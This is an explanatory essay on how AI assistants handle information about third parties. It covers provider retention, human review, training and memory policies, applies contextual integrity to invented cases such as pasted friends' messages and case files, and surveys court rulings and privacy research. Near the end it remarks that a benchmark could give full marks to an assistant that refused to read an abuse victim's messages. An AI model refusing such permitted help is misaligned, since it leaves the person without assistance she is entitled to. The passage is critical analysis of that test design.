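# Other People's Information in AI Assistants and the Privacy of People Never Consulted

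## How other people's information enters an assistant and where it goes

An AI assistant is a chatbot or agent that runs on a large language model, a program trained on large amounts of text to generate text. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are the best-known examples. People use assistants to draft letters, summarise documents and work out what to say to a difficult relative, and much of what they enter is about someone else, such as a patient, a tenant, an applicant for aid or the relative. A third party is a person whose information someone else enters into an assistant.

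Debate about chatbots and privacy has mostly dealt with users' own secrets. Other people mentioned in the same text can have as much at stake, and they usually have no say in whether it is sent. According to the theory of contextual integrity, a flow of information respects privacy when it follows the norms of the setting the information came from, so sending the text may itself be a breach. What happens to the text afterwards depends on systems that few users ever see.

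Suppose that over a few weeks of messages, Ruth's friend Owen has told her that he has stopped taking his medication, that his marriage is close to ending and that his employer knows about neither. She wants to answer him well, so she copies forty messages into ChatGPT to get help with a reply, and Owen never finds out.

### What happens to the pasted thread

Ruth's question and the forty messages together make up her prompt, the material a user gives an assistant to work on. The app sends the prompt to computers owned or rented by the provider, the company behind the assistant, where the model takes it as input and generates a reply. When Ruth asks a follow-up question, the system normally feeds in the earlier turns again with the new one, so Owen's messages go through the model each time the conversation continues.

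Under certain business contracts, the provider deletes the thread once the reply is finished. Under OpenAI's *US privacy policy*, updated in September 2026, a conversation on an ordinary account stays in storage until the user deletes it, and OpenAI then removes it within 30 days. There are exceptions for safety, fraud and legal demands, and for chats that OpenAI has already "de-identified" and detached from the account to improve its models. Storage time matters to Owen because a stored chat can later leak, or a court can demand it.

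People may also read the conversation. OpenAI allows authorised staff to open consumer chats to answer support requests, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. It logs each access and asks users not to enter sensitive information they would not want reviewed. Anthropic, which makes Claude, does not let its employees read conversations by default, with exceptions for chats that users submit as feedback and for enforcing its usage policy. *You Trust Your Chatbot With Everything. Should You?* (Christakis, 2026) compared the policies and interfaces of ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek as of February 2026 and found that all five providers reserve the right to have people read conversations, but only Gemini's interface warned users of this.

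Providers usually unlink a chat from the user's account before a reviewer sees it. That protects Ruth but does much less for Owen, whose name, marriage and employer are in the text itself. A reviewer can learn a lot from the text alone. *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, by King, Klyman and colleagues, recounts that contract workers who reviewed chat transcripts for Meta told reporters they routinely saw identifying details, and that the reporters identified at least one person from the chat data.

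The next possible use is training, the process of adjusting a model's internal numbers on large amounts of text until it predicts that text better. A provider that trains on chats adds Ruth's conversation, including Owen's messages, to that text. A model sometimes stores training text closely enough that someone can extract it, which researchers call memorization. King and Klyman's group at Stanford read 28 documents from Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI, mostly as of May 2025, and concluded that all six appear to train on consumer chats by default. Amazon's written policies do not address the matter, so the researchers relied on a notice in its chatbot's interface. Christakis reached the same conclusion about all five services in his later comparison, which brings the total to eight providers. Both studies rely on what the companies publish, and neither could inspect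 the systems to see what the companies actually do.

The providers' current pages support this, though they present it somewhat differently. OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, from March 2026, confirms that the company may train on content from its services for individuals unless they opt out. Anthropic used to train on chats only if a user had opted in, but its *Updates to our consumer terms* announced that existing users had to choose whether to allow training by 8 October 2025 to keep using Claude. King and colleagues count that as training by default, while Anthropic presents it as a choice, but in both accounts the user is the one who decides.

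Opting out of training also gives less protection than it seems to. At OpenAI, it applies only to new conversations. Christakis found at least two providers where clicking thumbs-up or thumbs-down once overrides the opt-out for the whole conversation. If Ruth has turned training off but gives a good answer a thumbs-up, the provider may still train on Owen's messages. Providers also cannot easily remove what a model has already learned. According to Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?*, when a user turns the setting off, the company stops using their chats for future training, but the data stays in training runs already under way and in models already trained.

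Some providers filter chats before training on them. In 2025, King and colleagues found that only Microsoft committed to removing specific details, such as names, phone numbers and addresses. OpenAI now says it takes steps to reduce the personal information in its training data, and Anthropic promises in *I would like to input sensitive data into my chats with Claude* to filter or obfuscate sensitive data. Neither company says how much gets through. Even if a filter removed every name, a chat could still show that a man with a particular job in a particular town has stopped his medication and that his marriage is failing, and his colleagues could probably identify him from those details.

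Finally, the information may go into memory, a feature that stores facts from past chats for the assistant to use in later ones. By May 2025 Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all offered a version of this, and some memory systems choose what to keep without instruction from the user. Such a system might keep a line from Ruth's chat saying that her friend Owen is off his medication and separating from his wife. OpenAI lets users delete conversations and memories separately, so Ruth would have to remember to delete both.

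ChatGPT can also use stored memories when it writes queries for outside search companies. According to Christakis, OpenAI has been testing advertisements in the United States on its free tier and Go subscription since February 2026, and when memory is on, past chats and stored memories help select the advertisements. OpenAI does not share conversations with advertisers, but Owen's troubles could still influence which advertisements Ruth sees.

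### Pasting, uploading, connecting and recording

Pasting a thread, as Ruth did, is the most deliberate way to give an assistant other people's information. She chose the thread, saw Owen's name on it, and could have changed his name or cut the line about his medication. People in her position may not make such changes, but they have a chance to.

A user who uploads a file may not consider everyone whose information is in it. A caseworker might upload a spreadsheet of four hundred aid applicants to find out which entries lack an address, probably without thinking about any individual applicant or about the column of medical notes that the task does not need. Providers' policies differ on whether they may train on uploaded files. Microsoft excluded their contents from training when King's group read its policies, whereas Amazon and Google did not. OpenAI counts files, images, audio and data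 from connected services as "Content", and reserves the right to train on it unless the user opts out.

A connector lets an assistant read a user's mailbox, calendar, files or other accounts. The user grants access once, and nobody decides whether to share any particular third party's information. From then on the assistant fetches whatever seems relevant to a request, which may be an email that a neighbour wrote three years ago or one that arrives next week. PPC Land's *Anthropic's new privacy policy adds biometric checks to Claude accounts* quotes terms under which Claude may retrieve content from connected services and may also send them a user's inputs and Claude's outputs to carry out a task. If Ruth had connected her mailbox and messages, the assistant could have retrieved Owen's words when she asked about something else.

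Recordings of meetings and voice conversations capture anyone within earshot. Christakis points out that a typed prompt contains what the user chose to type, while a voice session can pick up background conversation and remarks by people who did not agree to be recorded. Google advises users of Gemini Live, its voice mode, to ask permission before recording others, which is sensible but relies on the user to do it. OpenAI keeps audio clips for as long as the chat remains in the user's history. By default, Google does not use Live recordings to improve its services, though transcripts of the same sessions fall under its broader activity setting.

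Information can also move from one assistant to another. Google's privacy pages for its Gemini apps, updated in October 2026, have an entry for data that users import from other AI platforms. A user who imports an old chat history when switching providers also transfers any information it contains about other people.

### Consumer and business accounts

The rules depend on the kind of account. A consumer account is one that an individual opens under the provider's standard terms, whether free or paid. ChatGPT Plus and Pro are consumer plans, as are Claude Pro and Max, so a social worker who pays for her own subscription and pastes a case file into it is on consumer terms. An organisation holds a business account under a contract with the provider. The organisation that uses an assistant in its work, or whose staff do, is the deployer.

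Business and consumer accounts differ greatly on training. OpenAI commits in *Business data privacy, security, and compliance* not to train on business customers' inputs or outputs by default. Anthropic has given the same assurance, and Google makes a similar commitment for its Workspace products. King and colleagues describe the result as a two-tiered system, in which organisations get this protection by default while consumers have to seek it out. Retention differs less than one might expect, as Anthropic's *How long do you store my organization's data?* illustrates. The figures for Gemini's consumer version come from Terms.Law, a site that reviews companies' terms.

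| | Consumer account | Business account |
|---|---|---|
| Training | OpenAI may train on chats unless the user opts out; Anthropic may if the user's setting allows it | OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not train on customers' content by default |
| Storage | OpenAI and Anthropic: until the user deletes the chat, then up to 30 days. Anthropic may keep training copies for up to 5 years. Google: 18 months by default, or 72 hours if the user turns activity saving off | Anthropic: saved chats until the customer deletes them, then up to 30 days; traffic from customers' own software, up to 30 days |
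| Chats that safety systems flag | Anthropic: up to 2 years | Anthropic: up to 2 years |
| Human reading | All three allow it for some purposes; Google keeps reviewed chats for up to 3 years, even if the user deletes the originals | Google rules it out for Workspace content; Anthropic limits it to exceptions such as flagged chats |

Unlike consumer accounts, ChatGPT business accounts have administrators who can see what members submit, so a client's file may become visible to colleagues who had no part in the case.

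Some customers negotiate zero data retention, under which the provider keeps no copy of prompts and answers after processing them. This became a point of dispute in 2026. From 9 June, Anthropic required 30 days' storage for its most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, even from customers with zero-retention agreements. According to Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models*, the reason is that some misuse can be detected only by looking across many requests, such as when an attacker sends hundreds of slight variations of a forbidden request in the hope that one will work. The company states that its staff cannot read the stored data by default, that a small group of approved reviewers can open it when automated systems flag it, and that a tamper-proof log records each access.

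Banks, hospitals and law firms objected. In August, Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) described a rival approach, which OpenAI was testing, to detect patterns of misuse while keeping zero retention. By 2 September Anthropic had announced a system that holds the monitoring data in cloud storage under the customer's control. *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* (Willing, 2026) treats this as a reversal. Anthropic did move in that direction, but the change is narrower than the title suggests. Anthropic's *Covered Models*, which includes models from November 2026, still sets 30 days as the default minimum. Only eligible customers can use the company's strongest generally available models with zero retention, and only for their own internal applications and for a limited time. The AI company may therefore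 keep a copy of a hospital patient's record for a month, depending on which model the hospital uses and what it has negotiated.

### Why the third party is badly placed

Ruth, who shared the information, can use her account to turn off training, start a temporary chat that stays out of history and memory, or delete the thread later, but Owen, whom the information describes, has none of these controls.

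He also receives no notice. Privacy policies address "you", the person using the service, and Owen has no reason to read the policy of a product he may never have used. Even Ruth would struggle to explain the policy to him. King and colleagues had to go through at least six OpenAI documents to establish how the company handles chats, and they observe that most of the companies email customers about substantial changes to the main privacy policy but not about changes to the subsidiary ones.

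If Owen somehow found out, he could ask OpenAI for access or deletion through its web portal or by email, even without an account. He would have to explain that his information is in a conversation under someone else's name, and the simplest way to find that conversation would be to ask Ruth. If OpenAI had already detached a copy from her account for training, deleting the conversation would not remove that copy. Owen cannot use whatever rights the law gives him unless he knows the conversation exists, and only Ruth can tell him.

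OpenAI publishes one notice for people who do not use its services, which covers uploaded address books and shows how little such a notice can deliver. When a user chooses to upload contacts, OpenAI converts the phone numbers into coded form and checks whether any match an existing account. It tells the people whose numbers are uploaded that they may have rights to see or erase the information, but that they may be limited in exercising those rights because the import takes only seconds. OpenAI also says it may keep the coded numbers, linked to the user who uploaded them, in case the people they belong to sign up later.

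## Contextual integrity applied to case files, beneficiary records and private messages

Owen's lack of notice and control does not settle whether Ruth wronged him. People discuss their friends with others every day, often out of concern, and few ask permission first. To judge her paste, we need an account of when it is wrong to pass on another person's information. Helen Nissenbaum, now a professor of information science at Cornell Tech, proposed one such account, contextual integrity, in *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), eighteen years before ChatGPT appeared.

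Nissenbaum was concerned at the time with surveillance in public places. Many people object to street cameras, but a theory that protects only secrets gives them no grounds to, because the cameras record only what any passer-by could see. She borrowed the political philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that social life consists of separate spheres with their own principles of justice, and argued that each setting also has its own norms for information. Norms of appropriateness govern what people may reveal within a setting, and norms of distribution govern where the information may go next. *Privacy as Contextual Integrity (Part 2)* (2005), a blog post about the theory, gives the example that patients properly tell a doctor about their physical condition, but their salary is none of the doctor's business. Owen did nothing odd in telling a friend about his marriage. If there was a breach, it came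 when Ruth passed the messages on.

### Five parameters and a presumption

Nissenbaum (2019), in *Contextual Integrity Up and Down the Data Food Chain*, gives the most exact statement of the theory. A flow of information must follow the norms of its setting, and those norms must be legitimate. Each norm has five parameters: the person the information is about (the subject), the sender, the recipient, the type of information, such as symptoms, exam grades or earnings, and the transmission principle. The transmission principle is the condition under which the information moves, for example in confidence, with the subject's consent, because the law requires it, or for money.

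When a patient tells a doctor about a rash, the patient is both subject and sender, the doctor is the recipient, the type of information is a symptom, and the transmission principle is confidentiality. If the doctor then tells the patient's employer, the symptom is just as sensitive, but almost everyone would object. Nissenbaum insists on specifying all five parameters because people who look at one factor, such as whether the data is "sensitive", can miss the change that matters. Defenders of the street camera make this mistake when they point out that anyone could have seen the same thing. People on a street can see which passers-by are looking at them but not who is watching through a camera, so a condition of reciprocity has disappeared.

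Nissenbaum writes that under the theory there is "no presumption in favor of hoarding, holding, or stopping flow", and her examples of proper disclosure include tenants describing their finances to a building's owner. But telling one person something does not release it to everyone. In her 2010 book *Privacy in Context* (excerpted by the university networking consortium Internet2), she attacks the idea that information shared with anyone is from then on "up for grabs". Her 2019 article has an example that could be about Owen, in which she uses norms of information to explain the anger people feel when a good friend reveals the details of their troubled marriage.

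If a new practice changes the people involved, the type of information or the transmission principle in a way that departs from the settled norms of the setting, *Privacy in Context* treats it as a prima facie violation, meaning a breach unless someone can justify it. Nissenbaum gives settled norms this advantage because she thinks they usually reflect a compromise society has already reached among many interests. She anticipates the objection that rules often last because they suit the powerful, and hopes only that careful evaluation will expose such rules as well as it exposes bad innovations.

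That evaluation is the second step of the theory, and it can reverse the conclusion of the first. The evaluator considers who gains and who loses, then values such as fairness, autonomy and the balance of power, and finally whether the flow serves the purposes of the setting. Most privacy debates already cover interests and values, so the theory's distinctive contribution is the question about purposes. Nissenbaum illustrates it with the rule that doctors must report certain infectious diseases to public health officials. The rule breaks confidentiality, and some patients would rather it did not exist, but preventing contagion is one of the purposes of health care. The same reasoning explains why doctors should otherwise keep patients' information confidential. Patients who fear exposure may lie to their doctors or stay away, which harms their own health and other people's.

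### Three pastes, before and after

Ruth's case can be compared with those of two people who handle records for a living. Marta investigates reports of child abuse for a public agency, and she pastes a boy's case file into an assistant to draft a report for the court. Daniel works for a charity and uploads a spreadsheet of four hundred aid applicants so that the assistant can sort them by urgency. In these examples, all three use consumer accounts and have left training on. The table compares the flow that brought the information to each person with the flow created by sharing it with the assistant.

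| Parameter | Child's case file, pasted to draft a report | List of aid applicants, uploaded for sorting | Friend's messages, pasted for advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Subject | No change: the boy, his parents and the neighbour who reported them | Before: one applicant at a time. After: four hundred together | No change: Owen, his wife and, in places, Ruth |
| Sender | Before: the school, a doctor, the neighbour. After: Marta | Before: each applicant. After: Daniel | Before: Owen. After: Ruth |
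| Recipient | Before: the agency. After: the provider, including anyone who reviews chats for it | Before: the charity. After: the provider and its reviewers | Before: Ruth. After: the provider and its reviewers |
| Type of information | Before: injuries, absences from school, allegations. After: the same, plus a drafted judgement of the parents | Before: income, address, medical notes. After: the same, plus a rank for each applicant | Before: confidences between friends. After: the same, plus an opinion on Owen's state of mind |
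| Transmission principle | Before: a duty to report and investigate, in confidence. After: the provider's terms, which Marta accepted | Before: given in order to receive aid. After: the provider's terms, which Daniel accepted | Before: trust between friends. After: the provider's terms, which Ruth accepted |

Passing information on always changes the sender and recipient, and Marta does it as part of her job. She sends parts of the file to the court, the police and the boy's doctor, all of whom have a recognised role in protecting him. The provider has no such role and is involved in all three cases as a seller of software. In the bottom row, a contract that none of the people in the files has seen replaces three quite different conditions.

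OpenAI's policy also groups different types of information together as "Content", even though a symptom told to a doctor and a worry told to a friend have different norms. Ganesh, More and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy in Context Is Being Overlooked in the Age of General-Purpose LLMs*, trace this problem to product design. Developers used to build a system for one application and could choose protections that suited it, but the same chatbot now corrects grammar and gives medical or legal guidance.

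The pastes also create new information. Nissenbaum describes a "data food chain" in which people derive higher-order facts from lower-order ones. In the 1980s, for example, matching lists of welfare recipients against lists of federal employees could reveal welfare fraud that neither list showed alone. Similarly, no applicant gave the charity a rank, and Owen never gave Ruth a diagnosis. Whether it is acceptable to draw those inferences is a separate question from whether it was acceptable to share the underlying facts.

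Under the first step, all three pastes are prima facie violations. This assumes that the provider is a recipient, which a defender of the pastes would deny.

### A tool or a recipient?

Marta's agency probably keeps its files in an outside company's software. She writes reports in a word processor that may save copies to that company's servers, and she emails them through a webmail service. Nobody thinks the software company is therefore a party to the boy's case. If storing and carrying text does not make a company a recipient, it is hard to see why helping to write it should. On this view, the recipient row of the table is wrong, and most of the supposed breach did not happen.

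American courts faced a version of this dispute in 2026, in cases about litigants' own secrets. In *United States v. Heppner*, Rakoff (2026) ruled that prosecutors could inspect a criminal defendant's exchanges with an AI platform because neither attorney-client privilege nor the work-product doctrine, which protects material prepared for litigation, covered them. The law firm analysis *SDNY Court Considers Whether AI-Generated Documents Are Subject to Privilege Protections*, from Paul, Weiss, reports that one ground was that Heppner had no reasonable expectation of confidentiality, since he had accepted a policy under which Anthropic could train on users' data and disclose it to others, including regulators. Cleary Gottlieb's *Courts Grapple with Privilege Implications of AI* describes a footnote in which the judge treated sharing information with Claude and Anthropic like sharing it with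 any other outsider.

In *Warner v. Gilbarco*, where a litigant without a lawyer had used ChatGPT, a federal court in Michigan called generative AI programs "tools, not persons" and found that using one did not waive work-product protection (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). In a third case, *Morgan*, the court accepted that using an assistant technically discloses information to someone else but thought the information very unlikely to reach an opponent (NDNY FCBA, *Gen AI Functions as an Interlocutor*).

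These rulings conflict less than they seem to. Telling almost any outsider can destroy attorney-client privilege, because the privilege depends on confidentiality, while work product usually keeps its protection unless the material reaches an adversary or is likely to. Owen's interest is closer to privilege, since he trusted Ruth to keep his troubles to herself and has no courtroom opponent. Commentators on *Heppner* disagree about how much weight to give the provider's terms. Lawfare criticises the judge for treating the privacy policy as decisive. A note from the law firm Cahill, *SDNY Judge Finds Criminal Defendant's Case Strategy Communications with Gen AI Tool Not Privileged or Work Product*, points out that the court did not consider whether opting out of training might give a user more confidentiality. The Washington Legal Foundation adds that a non-public tool might change the analysis.

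One court has already distinguished between tools in this way. *Jeffries v. Harcros Chemicals Results in Case-Specific Ban on Open-Loop AI Tools* (Smith, 2026) reports that the court barred open-loop AI tools for all material the parties exchanged as evidence and required secure, closed-loop ones. Smith writes for Everlaw, which sells legal software with AI features and so has a commercial interest in the distinction. The distinction is still sensible because it is based on what happens to the text.

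Contextual integrity leads to a similar conclusion. Whether a language model is a person matters little, because recipients can be organisations. Nissenbaum's own examples include the tax authority and Cambridge Analytica, the political consultancy that obtained Facebook users' data. Part of the outrage in that case was about who had received the data. An AI provider is also an organisation, with staff, commercial interests and legal obligations.

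Users often overlook the company because the model is what answers them. For *When Disability Disclosure Travels*, Taheri, Carrington and colleagues (2026) interviewed twelve disabled American adults about what they tell assistants. Six found it freer or easier to disclose their disability to an assistant than to people, and they mostly pictured a helper that would not judge them. Three thought mainly of the company that stored the conversation, and they disclosed less than they would to a person they trusted. The sample is small and the interviews concern people's own information, but they suggest why Ruth might not feel she is telling anyone when she pastes in Owen's details. She is thinking about the assistant, but the risk to Owen comes mostly from the company.

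The comparison with webmail is still partly valid, because a company can handle text without becoming a recipient in any meaningful sense. A postal service carries letters but does not read them, keep copies or use what they contain. Some assistants come close to that standard, and others fall far short, depending on the account and its settings.

If the agency ran a model on its own computers, the file would stay there, and the comparison with a word processor would hold. Zero data retention comes close, though Marta has to trust the provider to keep its promise, as she would trust a courier. Storing the file for thirty days where staff normally cannot open it is more like webmail. But a child-protection file describes injuries to a child, so it may be more likely than most text to trigger a safety system, and the provider may then keep it longer and have someone read it.

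When human reviewers read Owen's words, the provider becomes a recipient in the plainest sense. How often this happens is disputed. Law360's *OpenAI Users Say 'Strangers' Review Millions Of Private Chats* covers a proposed class action, filed in September 2026, which alleges that people at outside companies review millions of ChatGPT conversations without users' consent. No court has yet ruled on the claim.

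A provider that trains on the text acts even less like a courier, because it uses the text to improve its own product, a purpose unrelated to protecting children, distributing aid or being a good friend. Training may also widen the audience, because any later user could receive a passage that the model has memorized. *What Does it Mean for a Language Model to Preserve Privacy?* (2022) argues that training a public model on text whose writers did not intend it for the public violates the expectations under which they shared it.

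People who depend on readers for private papers also care where the information goes. Taheri and colleagues cite a 2026 American Foundation for the Blind survey in which 60% of respondents would prefer an AI reader to a human one for sensitive documents if the tool neither saved nor shared the images. Only 17% of disabled respondents would prefer the AI reader if the images went to a technology company.

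An assistant differs from a word processor even if its provider acts as a perfect courier. Taheri and colleagues point out that turning on memory changes the transmission principle from disclosure for one task to disclosure that persists everywhere. A participant who did research for clients found that the assistant had mistaken a client's details for the participant's own, even listing the participant as working at organisations where they had never worked.

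Assistants also make claims about people. If the assistant tells Ruth that Owen's messages suggest bipolar disorder, she now has a medical guess about a friend who did not ask for one, and deleting the chat will not make her forget it. The courier comparison covers what the provider receives, not what the assistant tells the user.

### Asking for help with other people

People have long sought advice about others from sisters, priests, union representatives, helplines and newspaper columnists. Social workers discuss difficult families with their supervisors. People would be much worse at dealing with each other without these conversations, and the norms of friendship allow many of them. Ruth could tell her sister that a friend, Owen, has stopped taking his medication and ask how to raise it with him. Owen would probably not mind, especially if Ruth left out his name and her sister kept it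 to herself.

An assistant has some advantages over the sister, even from Owen's point of view. The sister might know him or his wife and mention the messages at a party, which a contractor reviewing chats in another country is unlikely to do. But the sister will soon forget most of it, and she has no written copy of forty messages. The result therefore depends on the comparison. Pasting the messages looks like a betrayal if the standard is a friend who keeps every secret, but it looks like a familiar act with an unfamiliar recipient when compared with ordinary talk among friends. Nissenbaum came to accept that some new practices have no good precedent, in which case the evaluator can map the flow and go straight to interests, values and purposes.

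A person in an abusive relationship is a harder case for a simple rule. Nadia's partner sends her messages that swing between affection and threats, and he has cut her off from most of her friends. She pastes several months of the messages into an assistant and asks whether the pattern is dangerous. Like Owen, he is a third party. He has not agreed to this and never would.

Long-settled norms make messages between partners private, so Nadia's pasting of them is also a prima facie violation, though a weak one, since the police, courts and refuges routinely read threatening messages. The evaluation then favours her decisively, because she gains some safety and he loses only his ability to frighten her unobserved. A rule against sharing the messages would strengthen the person who already has the power. The purposes of an intimate relationship include trust and care, so he cannot appeal to them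 to protect his threats. Nissenbaum has written that norms sometimes reveal "the oppressive victories of some interests over others", and a norm that stopped Nadia from showing anyone these messages would be such a victory.

The argument applies only to the information she needs to understand her situation, not to her sister-in-law's medical news in the same thread. The assistant could still misjudge the danger. She should also avoid leaving the chat where he might find it.

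Now suppose he pastes Nadia's messages into the same assistant, on the same kind of account, and asks whether she is planning to leave him. The sender is again one partner and the subject is the other, and the provider receives the same type of information under the same terms. The two pastes are nearly identical on the five parameters, yet his is clearly wrong. They differ in how he intends to use the answer.

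Anupam Datta, a computer scientist who worked with Nissenbaum on a formal version of the theory, urged her to fill this gap in her list by adding a parameter for use, and by 2019 she was increasingly inclined to agree. Her own reason was that a company can take over another and acquire data that the rules would not have let it receive directly. Assistants are another reason to add the parameter, because the user chooses the purpose and can change it with every question.

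### The same records, weighed twice

Marta's paste may or may not be justified. The boy needs an accurate report to reach the court on time, and Marta has too little time for all her cases. The paste is reasonably defensible if her agency has a contract that rules out training and limits storage, she removes the neighbour's name and anything else the report does not need, and she checks every sentence of the report against the file. The report serves the purpose of child protection, which is to keep the boy safe.

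Using her personal account would save her the same time, but it would create a copy that the agency does not know about and cannot delete. If people in the area learned that case files ended up in staff members' personal chatbot accounts, some neighbours and teachers might report less, much as frightened patients tell their doctors less, and that would undermine the work the chatbot was supposed to help with.

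On either account, the parents, who could lose their child, face a further risk. If the assistant's description of their conduct reaches the judge without anyone checking it, the process is unfair to them, however strict the contract.

How much information Daniel needs to share from his spreadsheet depends on the task. Finding entries that lack an address requires only a reference number and one column, so almost nothing about anyone has to leave the charity. Ranking applicants by urgency requires details of illness and income. Sharing these might be acceptable on a suitable business account if a person makes the final decisions, because the applicants gave those details so that the charity could judge their need.

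If Daniel asked the assistant which applicants were probably lying, he would be using their accounts of hardship as evidence against them. Applicants who knew this might leave out embarrassing facts or not apply, and the charity would miss people it exists to help. Applicants also have no bargaining power. Deleting the spreadsheet afterwards would not fix these problems, so the upload fails the second step even though it might pass every test of data security.

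Ruth's case is smaller. She wanted help with one reply, and the forty messages she pasted were far more than the task required. A few sentences about an unnamed friend would have got her most of the same advice. But if Owen's latest messages had hinted at suicide and she couldn't reach anyone else, pasting the whole thread would have been defensible, because friendship sometimes requires breaking a confidence.

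Nissenbaum gives no rule for how much each consideration should count, and two careful people could disagree about Daniel's ranking. For lawyers this is a serious weakness. *The Danger of Contextual Integrity* argues that, as a legal standard, the theory's complexity would favour data-hungry corporations over individuals. A company can have a large legal department describe its purposes attractively, but Owen cannot hire anyone to do the same for him. Organisations may therefore do better to use the theory when they write their rules than to have staff work through it before pasting anything into an assistant.

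### Consent, interdependence and populations

A simpler account of privacy would have settled Ruth's case at once. The legal philosopher Charles Fried defined privacy as "the control we have over information about ourselves" (quoted in Shmatikov, *0x1A Great Papers in Computer Security*). If privacy is control, Ruth wronged Owen by not asking him. The rule is easy to follow, and it is often right between adult friends, who can ask each other by text message.

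In the other cases it works badly. It would let Nadia's partner veto her getting help, and let parents under investigation block a report about their son. Daniel's applicants might all tick a box, but a person who needs food this week has little real choice. Control is also hard to assign when a thread is about two people, because Ruth has some claim to discuss a conversation she took part in.

Contextual integrity treats consent as one transmission principle among many. Nissenbaum (2011), in *A Contextual Approach to Privacy Online*, argues that better privacy notices cannot save the consent model, because it assumes that people can understand everything relevant to their choice when they strike a bargain with a company. For third parties such as Owen, the model fails even earlier, because they are not part of the bargain. The idea of control still has wide appeal. When Tran, Lu and colleagues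 (2025), in *Understanding Privacy Norms Around LLM-Based Chatbots*, surveyed 300 ChatGPT users about uses of their own chats, consent and anonymity affected the ratings, but the recipient did not.

Research on interdependent privacy examines how one person's privacy depends on what others choose to share. *IDP-Bench* (Hussain, Vincent and colleagues, 2026) summarises this research. Humbert and colleagues (2019) traced the interdependence to two sources. Some data involves several people directly, such as a group photo or a shared calendar entry. In other cases, facts about one person can be evidence about another, because relatives share genes and friends tend to resemble each other. Marta's file has both kinds of information. It records what the parents did, and a note on the mother's inherited illness also reveals something about the boy's own health.

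Kamleitner and Mitchell (2019) divided the sharer's responsibility into three stages: realization that data is flowing, recognition that someone else has a stake in it, and respect, which means acting with that person in mind. People fail at different stages. Realization is hardest for someone who has connected a mailbox. Recognition is hardest for Daniel, who may see rows of data rather than people. Ruth may feel that messages on her own phone are hers to use.

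The distinction matters in practice because an on-screen warning may help with the first two failures but does little for someone who knows what is at stake and goes ahead anyway. Hussain and colleagues cite Franz and Benlian (2022), who found that making people more aware of the consequences can reduce how much they disclose about others.

This account explains why third parties are exposed but not which disclosures are wrong. Nadia is right to paste her partner's messages even though she realises he has a stake in them. Hussain and colleagues use contextual integrity to judge whether sharing is appropriate. The two theories fit together well, since interdependent privacy describes how people come to share others' information and contextual integrity provides the standard for judging it.

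The legal scholar Salomé Viljoen focuses even less on the individual. Hussain and colleagues cite her observation that much of the value of data comes from the relations among people that it reveals. In *A Relational Theory of Data Governance* (2021), she distinguishes the vertical relation between a person and the company that collects their data from the horizontal relations that data creates among people who share some characteristic. Companies use data about some people to predict or influence others like them. Individual rights cover the vertical relation but mostly not the horizontal ones, so Viljoen argues for collective, democratic decisions about which uses of data are legitimate.

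Applied to Daniel's spreadsheet, Viljoen's account covers people the other accounts overlook. The charity might use this year's applications to work out which details signal urgent need, then sort next year's applications by those details. Next year's applicants are not in the upload, and this year's applicants cannot consent for them. If the pattern misjudges people in shared housing, for example, it will still harm next year's applicants in that situation. Interdependent privacy concerns people whom the data describes or identifies, whereas Viljoen's concern includes anyone the pattern affects.

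Nissenbaum's second step could treat such effects as matters of fairness, but she starts from a particular flow of information about particular people, and an evaluator could easily stop there. Viljoen's approach is less useful for Ruth and Owen, whose problem is a broken confidence between two people. A hospital or charity with thousands of records needs both approaches.

### How language-model research uses the theory

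Computer scientists have used contextual integrity to test assistants. Shvartzshnaider and Duddu (2025), in *Position: Contextual Integrity is Inadequately Applied to Language Models*, checked nine such works against four basic claims of the theory. Seven specified flows by all five parameters. Only one measured whether flows were appropriate, while the others measured something narrower, such as leaks of sensitive data or violations of law. None worked from actual social norms or mentioned the second step.

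The researchers had used statutes or people's survey answers in place of norms, and Shvartzshnaider and Duddu object to both. Photographing a stranger on a train may be legal and still violate the stranger's privacy. The rule that doctors report infectious diseases may be justified even if patients dislike it. Zhang, Guo and Li (2024), in *Privacy Leakage Overshadowed by Views of AI*, add that judgements of harm vary by person and scenario, so it is risky to let a language model decide what counts as a violation.

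Shvartzshnaider and Duddu see some value in the earlier work, and their own standard is hard to meet. Researchers who need thousands of test cases cannot convene a panel of social workers and families for each one. Checking whether an assistant reveals a medical detail to an employer is useful even if nobody has carefully established the norm. The shortcuts matter most when departing from the norm is justified, as in Nadia's case, because a test that covers only the first step will count the departure as an error.

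Commercial tools have the opposite problem of ignoring the setting. Ganesh and colleagues examined eleven publicly available products for protecting prompts and found that all of them targeted general chatbot use. More than three-quarters of the 31 research papers they reviewed also proposed general-purpose methods. A general redaction tool, which removes identifying details before text goes to an assistant, might strip the name of Nadia's partner and the dates of his threats, although she needs the dates to show that the threats are becoming more frequent. In the boy's file, the same tool could leave a description of his injuries that everyone at his school would recognise.

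Test design can also build in a bias against disclosure. Every scenario in IDP-Bench describes a flow of information that violates a norm, so when the researchers ask a model whether the sharing is appropriate, the correct answer is always no. An assistant that refused to read Nadia's messages could get full marks on that question.

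## What real conversations contain and how stored conversations get out

Ruth, Marta and Daniel are invented, so their cases cannot show how often real users do what they did. Providers could find out, but they seldom let independent researchers read conversations. Researchers have therefore relied on chats that users gave up in exchange for free access, published through a link or donated for a few dollars.

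### What researchers found in the chats

WildChat, published in 2024, is a collection of a million conversations from people who got free access to OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 in return for letting their chats be collected and released. *Trust No Bot* (Mireshghallah, Antoniak and colleagues, 2024) sampled 5,000 of the English conversations, at most one per internet address, and ran them through a commercial Microsoft tool that flags personal details. The tool flagged something in over 70% of the queries, even though the text had already been filtered to remove such details. The researchers checked the tool's output by hand and dropped the least reliable categories, such as passport numbers (one of which was real), but they give no overall accuracy figure.

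The 70% figure is less alarming than it sounds, because the tool also counts names of organisations, dates and web addresses. It flagged a person's name in 89% of conversations that involved writing a story, and many of those names belong to fictional characters. The study's best-known figure is that 48% of translation requests contained a person's name. Names also appeared in 60% of conversations about summarising a text, 63% of those seeking personal advice and 46% of those asking for help with a message. People seldom need their own name translated or summarised, so many of these names probably belong to someone else, though some will be politicians or celebrities in news articles.

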